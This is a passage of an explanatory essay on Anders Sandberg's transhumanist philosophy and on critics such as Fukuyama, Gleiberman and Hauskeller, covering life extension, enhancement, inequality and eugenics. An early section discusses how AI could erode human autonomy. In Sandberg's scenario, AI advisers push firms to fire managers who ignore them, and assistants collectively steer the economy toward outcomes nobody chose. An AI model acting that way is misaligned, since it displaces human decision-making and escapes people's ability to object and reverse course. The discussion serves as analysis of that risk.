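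Some control, however, may be necessary for survival. Sandberg says it is probably easier to stop AI from helping people make biological weapons if there are only a few advanced models, but creativity and democracy may do better if people can make their own. The same conflict arises on a global scale with what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single authority that can solve any coordination problem and enforce the solution. Although Sandberg fears systems that make everyone do the same thing, he told 80,000 Hours that a singleton might usefully keep humanity from destroying itself. It might even be worth a loss of autonomy, but people would need to think carefully about the trade-off. A singleton makes humanity more likely to survive, but may leave future generations with fewer options.

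### *Law, Liberty and Leviathan*

Sandberg put *Grand Futures* aside to write a book about this problem, *Law, Liberty and Leviathan*, which he said in 2025 was 600 pages long. One of his talks on its themes, *Serf's up* (Sandberg, 2023), a seminar in Stockholm, starts from the wars, famines and pandemics that happen when people fail to coordinate. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes proposed a sovereign, the Leviathan, with enough power to keep the peace, and Bostrom's singleton belongs to the same tradition. Sandberg argues that law already does much to keep the peace without a single mind in charge, because it makes people's behaviour predictable enough that it makes sense to cooperate with them.

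In *Law, Liberty and Leviathan*, a Foresight Institute talk that shares its title with the book, Sandberg applies this to institutions from queues to markets. These institutions let people solve problems together that none of them could solve alone, and until now they have depended on individuals making their own decisions. If AI can do that thinking instead, human autonomy is no longer essential to prosperity. That would remove a practical protection for freedom, because a ruler who wants a rich country would have less reason to let people think for themselves.

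Sandberg sees two ways people could lose their autonomy to AI. AI systems could disempower them without anyone intending it, which he counts as a failure of alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want). Or the systems could work so well that it would be rational for people to hand over their decisions to them. He calls this "the serfdom conclusion". People might then be safe and prosperous but dependent on AI, as serfs were on a lord.

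He described to the Future of Life Institute how this might begin. Companies take on AI advisers, whose good advice includes firing managers who ignore the advisers. The companies that do so perform better. Everyone's digital assistants start making arrangements with one another. Each assistant serves its user well, but together they push the economy towards something nobody chose. For reasons no one can explain, the price of nickel rises so far that companies start mining the asteroid belt for it. By then it is very hard for people inside the system to act together against it.

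The podcast's host, Gus Docker, asked whether someone from 1800 would say that the present had gone wrong too. Sandberg agreed that they might be appalled by gender equality, for example. But people arrived at it through a long argument among themselves, and can still give their reasons. The drift he fears would come from exchanges between programs. This distinction is useful but probably too simple, since much past change came from machines and prices, and people found reasons for it afterwards. It may matter more whether people can still object to a change and reverse it.

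Sandberg therefore thinks the system as a whole has to stay responsive to people, and that aligning each AI with its user would not be enough. He hopes for a "cyborg civilization" in which superintelligent systems help guide and coordinate society while humans keep a real part in setting its goals. People would argue with the machines and test what they were told, for instance by running a proof through an independent checker or asking a second AI to look for fakery. Sandberg admits that such tests work better for facts about the material world than for questions of right and wrong, which is a problem because uncertainty about value was the reason for keeping options open.

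If the lord really does decide better, the problem with serfdom may be that the serf cannot refuse. A patient who always follows her doctor's advice keeps her autonomy as long as she can refuse it, but the managers in Sandberg's example could refuse only by losing their jobs. If so, protecting autonomy means letting people refuse without a heavy penalty, and society would have to accept some decisions that are worse than the ones AI would have made. In the Foresight talk, Sandberg treats it as an open question whether humanity can have the benefits of much better coordination and still keep "a liveable niche".

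### Present poverty and injustice

Diéguez asked Sandberg about the complaint that transhumanists neglect hunger, poverty and injustice. Sandberg replied that transhumanists differ on this, as they do in politics, and admitted that some are selfish and don't care. He also said that spending *all* available resources on the present would leave important risks unaddressed and lose important opportunities.

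Sandberg's main example is the mobile phone. Early models were little more than toys for rich executives, but their spread in the West made phones much cheaper and better. By 2015 smartphones were spreading quickly in developing countries, where they gave people access to banking and to information that monopolies had controlled. He argues that the money spent on phones in the early 1990s would have done far less good if it had gone directly to fighting poverty.

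He concedes that not every innovation works out so well for everyone. The phone is an example picked with hindsight, and someone arguing the opposite could pick Concorde, which carried wealthy passengers across the Atlantic for decades and never became cheap. Sandberg's rough rule is that the prices of drugs and gadgets usually fall steeply, while services remain expensive unless someone can automate them. A pill that slowed ageing could therefore become cheap, as the phone did, but a treatment that needed months of a specialist's attention might not. He expects governments would pay for enhancements that greatly affect people's lives, as they pay for schools and health care. That is plausible in a country with a working health service, but less so where the poorest people live.

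The example doesn't justify work on existential risk, because preventing an engineered pandemic isn't a product that rich customers make cheaper for everyone else. That work needs a different defence, such as the fact that a pandemic would kill poor people too. The critics' complaint is strongest against Sandberg's claim that existential risks are of *overwhelming* importance. Few critics want to spend everything on the present, but if one cause outweighs all others, probably little would be left for the poor. Sandberg can answer them with his own advice to hedge between ethical theories, since someone who hedges would not spend everything on the far future.

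### Concern for the future as transhumanism renamed

Other critics doubt that the concern for future generations is what it seems. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, a University of Antwerp working paper, describes effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, as a Trojan horse for transhumanism. She argues that longtermism, the movement's name for making the long-term future a key moral priority, has an agenda of superintelligent AI, space settlement and human enhancement that Bostrom and other transhumanists were already promoting around 2000. She cites a 2002 strategy document in which the transhumanist James Hughes advised transhumanists to stress safety and fairness to win public support. On her account, talk of catastrophe protects the project by admitting its dangers in advance, while its supporters keep calling for the same technologies.

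Longterm Wiki's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises a related argument from 2024 by the philosopher Émile Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru. They group transhumanism, longtermism and five other movements under the acronym TESCREAL, and argue that all have roots in eugenics and use artificial general intelligence to promise a utopia. Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* questions whether the label explains anything. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* argues against Torres that transhumanism is not an inherent part of longtermism, though some longtermists have good reasons to support it. In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres answers a critique by Avital Balwit, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, and remarks that she was defending the views of her boss, Bostrom.

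Sandberg does not appear to have replied directly to Gleiberman or to Torres and Gebru, although he and Torres co-authored *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019). His 2015 interview comes close to an answer. In it he said openly that concern about existential risk grows out of transhumanism, and he still calls himself a transhumanist, so he has not disguised the connection. Gleiberman's history also fits his account as well as hers, because if concern about existential risk grows out of transhumanism, we would expect the same people to hold both. Hughes's advice shows that some transhumanists thought about how to present themselves, but it doesn't show that the fear of catastrophe was insincere.

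Someone who loves human life as it is also has good reason to prevent extinction, but would disagree with transhumanists about lock-in. Gleiberman points out that Bostrom would consider it a catastrophe if humanity never developed the technologies, and Sandberg likewise counts a permanent cap on humanity's development as an existential loss. Suppose that people everywhere freely and permanently decided to remain human. A transhumanist would think that most of the future's value had been lost, while someone who thinks the human condition is good would have no objection. On this point the critics are right that the concept of existential risk, as Sandberg uses it, already contains a transhumanist judgement about what the future is for.

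## Critics of changing human nature, and Sandberg's replies

In *Transhumanism*, an essay for *Foreign Policy* magazine's feature on the world's most dangerous ideas, the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2004) suggests that equality would be the first thing people lose by changing the human condition. He agrees with transhumanists that human beings are "a pretty sorry mess", with their diseases, short lives and violence, and that wanting something better looks reasonable, especially when the changes come in small steps. That appeal is part of what worries him, because people may accept one attractive biotechnology after another without noticing the moral harm.

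When Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1776 that all men are created equal, he left out women and black people. Advanced societies slowly and painfully came to accept that being human is enough to entitle someone to political and legal equality. Fukuyama thinks this equality rests on a belief that everyone shares a human essence, which matters far more than differences in skin colour, beauty or intelligence. Transhumanists want to modify that essence, and Fukuyama asks what rights people would claim if they turned themselves into something superior, and what rights they would have compared with the people they left behind.

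Sandberg replies, in Sandberg and Diéguez, that nobody can define the essence in a way that does what Fukuyama wants. A narrow definition would repeat the old mistake of denying full moral standing to women, other races, or people with unusual sexualities or brains. A broad one, such as having moral agency (the capacity to act on moral reasons and answer for what one does), would include posthumans too. He argues that becoming a new species would have no clear moral importance unless its members lost key parts of that agency, which he thinks few people would choose.

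This argument works well against anyone who wants to deny posthumans equal rights. But Fukuyama is at least as worried about the rights of ordinary humans, and basing rights on moral agency protects them poorly. Moral agency comes in degrees, so beings with much more of it could argue that they deserve more rights. Sandberg could answer that rights depend on reaching a threshold, just as every adult citizen gets one vote however little they know about politics. Posthumans might agree and then add a second, higher threshold, as humans have done between themselves and apes. Basing rights on moral agency also leaves out newborn babies, who have none, while giving rights to every member of the species would protect them.

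It may be better to say that being human is sufficient for equal rights but not necessary. Babies would then qualify because they are human, and posthumans because they are moral agents. This avoids Sandberg's dilemma without excluding anyone he wants to include. It doesn't settle whether posthumans would respect the rule once they were stronger than humans.

Sandberg also compares the gradual change of *Homo sapiens* into a new species with the evolution of *Homo erectus* into *Homo sapiens*. In his view, the world may have lost a little diversity then, but the members of the new species gained a great deal. He is judging as a member of that new species, however. The comparison also fits only a change that includes everyone, whereas Fukuyama fears that some will move ahead while others stay as they are. Sandberg's coral reef of posthuman species would produce that situation. The Neanderthals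 may be a closer parallel, since they lived alongside *Homo sapiens* in Europe for thousands of years before they disappeared, and archaeologists still disagree about how far our ancestors were responsible. Sandberg discussed the danger of armed struggle between transhumanists and "neo-luddites" with the podcaster Nikola Danaylov in *Transhumanist Anders Sandberg* (2012).

### Death and vulnerability

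In *Ephemeroi*, the philosopher Michael Hauskeller (2019) asks what it is like to be a transhumanist. He interprets the wish to overcome the human condition as a reaction to the experience of being weak, vulnerable and mortal, and argues instead that vulnerability has positive worth.

Hauskeller also challenges Max More's view that meaning lies in endless improvement. If meaning requires improvement that never stops, then nobody who has died lived a meaningful life, which is very hard to believe of, for example, a nurse who sat with the dying for forty years.

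Sandberg's own views make the problem worse for More. In *Desperately Seeking Eternity*, a radio essay the BBC broadcast in March 2016, he says that life extension cannot make anyone immortal, because people who no longer aged would still die from accidents and violence. If the risk of dying in any year is a constant *p*, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows, however small *p* is. A yearly risk of one in 10,000 would give people an average of 10,000 more years, but they would still eventually die. On a strict reading of More's view, medicine could therefore never make any life meaningful.

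Max More could mean only that improvement has no final goal, not that it must go on forever. On that reading, a violinist who was still getting better when she died at 80 would have lived meaningfully. But then people can have meaningful lives within the current human lifespan, and the case for extending it has to rest on something else.

In the extract in Fight Aging!'s *Anders Sandberg on Working Towards Radical Life Extension*, Sandberg compares a death to the burning of a library, because experiences, skills and relationships that took a lifetime to build disappear. Nobody can stop every fire, but people can make fires rare. He partly agrees with Hauskeller, saying that many people who want radical life extension are afraid of dying. He considers this a bad motive, because death will come sooner or later and someone who lives only to escape it has "a diminished way of life". He thinks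 people should want to live longer because they love life.

This shows that a transhumanist need not be running away from anything, but it leaves open whether vulnerability has value. A critic could argue that courage needs danger, and that people cherish each other partly because they could lose each other. That argument only supports keeping some vulnerability, and Sandberg's long-lived people would still have plenty. Parents in rich countries are far less likely to lose a child than parents were two centuries ago, and hardly anyone thinks they love their children less. A critic would have to explain why the present amount of vulnerability is the right one. Very long lives may still create a problem, because someone with 10,000 years to lose might be afraid to cross the road. Sandberg and Danaylov discussed how life expectancy affects people's willingness to take risks, so Sandberg was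 at least aware of this problem.

Sandberg thinks boredom depends on the person. He has met 18-year-olds who don't want to live past 20, while his grandmother was still active at 105. Some people keep finding new meaning, and others get bored on a Sunday afternoon. People tend to think a life needs an ending, as a book does, but he points out that books can be pamphlets, thick epics or fantasy series that never finish. This is a good answer to the claim that long life would bore everyone. Nobody has yet tested it over 500 years, and a very long life might still become tedious, but anyone who tired of it could refuse further treatment.

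Fukuyama makes a different argument for death, that mortality helps the species survive and adapt. Sandberg replies that nobody keeps a culture fresh by burning its archives. He notes that gay rights went from unthinkable to orthodox faster than women's suffrage went from academic idea to political practice, although people were living longer. If long lives did slow change, he would consider term limits for professors and chief executives. But two examples don't establish a trend, and term limits work only on people who obey them, while death has also removed many tyrants who did not. Since Sandberg dreads permanent political control, he should see this as a serious drawback of abolishing ageing, though it hardly justifies letting everyone else die.

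Another question is whether someone would remain the same person over a very long life. Sandberg told Danaylov, "That which does not kill us only makes us stranger." In Sandberg and Diéguez, he says that continuity matters to some extent. A posthuman might remember its human years the way adults dimly remember early childhood, when they had little in common with the people they are now. But he adds that personal identity may be overrated, and that whether anyone in the future continues our own lives may matter less than whether people then lead grand and meaningful lives.

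In The Independent's *Against the Grain*, Sandberg expects that people will one day copy their brains into computers and gain "a kind of immortality", though he says the scanning method would pulverise the original brain. Someone who cared only about the future containing good lives could accept uploading more easily, because they would not need to ask whether the copy was the same person. They would also have less reason to extend anyone's life, because new people could have good lives instead. The burning library is part of an answer, because a newborn child does not replace what an old woman knew or the friends she had. So Sandberg can hold both views, provided he thinks that identity matters less than people suppose and that relationships matter a lot.

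### Whether nature knows best

Fukuyama's other argument is that human traits depend on one another. People who were never aggressive could not defend themselves, he says, and people who never felt jealousy would never feel love. Changing one key trait would therefore change others, with results that nobody can foresee. He asks people to be as humble about human nature as environmentalists have taught them to be about the rest of nature.

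In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) accept that there is some truth in this. Doctors often fail even when they try to repair the body, so improving a healthy one should be harder still. For any proposed improvement, they ask why people have not already evolved to be that way, a test they call the evolutionary optimality challenge. They imagine evolution as a superb engineer and find three kinds of reasons why a much worse engineer might still improve on the design.

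Conditions may have changed since humans evolved, so that an old compromise is no longer the best one. The brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, or 60 per cent in newborns. When food was scarce, a brain that used more energy could have been fatal. Many people now have more than enough to eat, so a drug that increased mental energy but burned more calories might be worth taking. Bostrom and Sandberg are more cautious about stimulants such as modafinil that keep people awake. Sleep does more than save energy, and scientists do not fully understand its other functions, so plentiful food would not make it safe to sleep less.

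Another possible answer is that natural selection favours whatever spreads genes, while people care about other things, as their use of contraception shows. Bostrom and Sandberg imagine a drug that makes people more compassionate. The body could probably have evolved to produce a similar substance, so greater compassion must have had some disadvantage for our ancestors. They suggest that a very compassionate person would have been worse at threatening savage revenge, would have spared enemies who later came back, and would have helped strangers who never returned the favour. These tendencies make an individual less likely to leave descendants, but they may be good for society. The drug passes their test if people understand its evolutionary disadvantages and accept them.

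Finally, some improvements are beyond evolution because it works in small steps, each of which has to be no worse than the last. The appendix easily becomes infected, and our ancestors might have been better off without one. A surgeon can remove it in one operation, but selection could not shrink it away gradually because a smaller appendix is *more* likely to become infected.

Bostrom and Sandberg's test concedes a lot to the critic. If none of the three answers applies, they think the change will probably fail or backfire, and that attempting it may be hubristic. If nobody can work out why evolution left a trait as it is, they advise great caution unless there is other good evidence that the change is safe. They also expect a hidden drawback whenever an improvement seems too easy. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, the updated version by Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021),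 mentions mice engineered to have better memories, which also turned out to be more sensitive to pain. Passing the test removes only one reason to be suspicious of a change, and the change still needs clinical trials.

Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan objected that the test treats evolution as better at design than it is. Bostrom and colleagues answer that this mistake would only make the test too strict. It would raise false alarms about harmless changes, but a change that passed would be even more likely to be safe. That seems right, but the test could also give false reassurance, which is more worrying. Plausible stories about life on the African savannah are easy to invent and hard to check, so someone who badly wants a drug to pass can usually find one in which it does.

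Fukuyama could also point out that the compassion drug illustrates his own argument. A population that was bad at threatening retaliation would be vulnerable to any neighbour who refused the drug, so the drug's benefit to society depends on who else takes it. Sandberg later returned to this kind of problem in a 2017 game-theory paper with J. Fabiano on moral enhancement and the stability of society.

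Still, Fukuyama is wrong that people can never foresee the results of changing a trait, as the appendix shows. The test is Sandberg's best reply because it separates the cases where an evolved trait is probably better than our changes to it from those where it probably isn't. It is most useful for modest changes to human bodies. It can explain why evolution never produced brains with silicon chips, but it doesn't help much in predicting what a mind with many such chips would be like.

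### Inequality

Fukuyama expects that people in the poorest countries will not be able to afford the new biotechnology. Sandberg forecasts that drugs and gadgets will become cheap while services stay expensive, which is a partial answer. In The Independent, he gives modafinil as an example of an enhancer that is already cheap, and genetic treatment in a hospital as one that would remain expensive. He adds that people do not object to education for being a "terribly expensive kind of intelligence amplifier". They do object to unequal access to it, which is one reason governments pay for schools.

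In Sandberg and Diéguez, Sandberg says that whether inequality is a reason to restrict enhancement depends on one's political philosophy. A classical liberal would say it is not, and Sandberg describes his own case for morphological freedom as a classical liberal view. A social democrat would be troubled by enhancements that widened the gap between people, but might follow the philosopher John Rawls and allow them if they did enough for the worst off. Sandberg would like people to treat these as practical questions about taxes, privacy and rights of access, which societies already know how to discuss. He also expects that making many people smarter or healthier will do more good than improving a few, so even a society without strong views on equality has a reason to spread the benefits.

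Lower prices would not solve the problem of competition. If parents enhance their children to win the best jobs, each family has to keep up with the others and nobody gains an advantage. Sandberg acknowledges this danger in The Independent but blames it on a bad idea of what society is about, not on enhancement. Cheap enhancements would make the competition worse, since everyone could afford to take part and would find it harder to stay out. Fukuyama's question of whether anyone could refuse to follow without losing out therefore remains open even if prices fall. The problem is less serious for enhancements such as better health, which are worth having even when everybody else has them.

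### Eugenics and children

Diéguez asked Sandberg about "liberal eugenics", in which parents rather than the state choose their children's traits. Sandberg thinks it avoids what was wrong with the old eugenics, because it involves no state coercion, no single standard of genetic perfection, and no collective aim that the children must serve. He also expects inherited changes to matter less than people fear, because by the time an enhanced child has grown up, others the same age may get much the same benefits from gene therapy, drugs or implants.

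The absence of coercion is a real difference. Variety is less certain, because parents who choose freely but compete for the same jobs may well choose the same traits. The children could end up more alike than Sandberg would wish, even if no official set a standard of perfection.

Sandberg acknowledges that his defence of liberal eugenics does not get transhumanism "off the hook". He thinks the central problem is changing someone who cannot yet consent, whether the change is genetic or not. Many enhancements, including connections between brains and machines, may have to start early so that the growing body and mind can incorporate them. Sandberg finds changes made before there is a person relatively unproblematic, though he knows that others disagree. Here he accepts the philosopher Julian Savulescu's principle of procreative beneficence, which says that people who have a choice should,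 other things being equal, have the child with the best chance of a good life.

This fits awkwardly with his refusal to say that adults ought to become posthuman. He rejected that duty because it would make some directions of change wrong, but a duty to have the child with the best prospects also ranks some directions above others. He can say that the principle is moral advice to parents and not something a government should enforce. But parents would still need a view of what a good life is, and transhumanism, as he describes it, does not provide one.

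Sandberg says he has no succinct answer for how parents should balance a child's good against the child's independence once the child is becoming a person. He thinks it depends on the details of actual parenthood. As a rough guide, he writes in The Independent that an enhancement is acceptable if it widens the child's choices and very bad if it reduces them. By this test, making a child live longer would be acceptable, but making a child more religious would not. But many changes widen some choices and reduce others. A cochlear implant makes it easier for a deaf child to live among hearing people, while some deaf adults believe it makes the child less likely to grow up at home in sign language and the deaf community. Parents who wait until the child can choose lose most of the implant's benefit, because children born deaf learn spoken language much better if they receive it in their first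 years.
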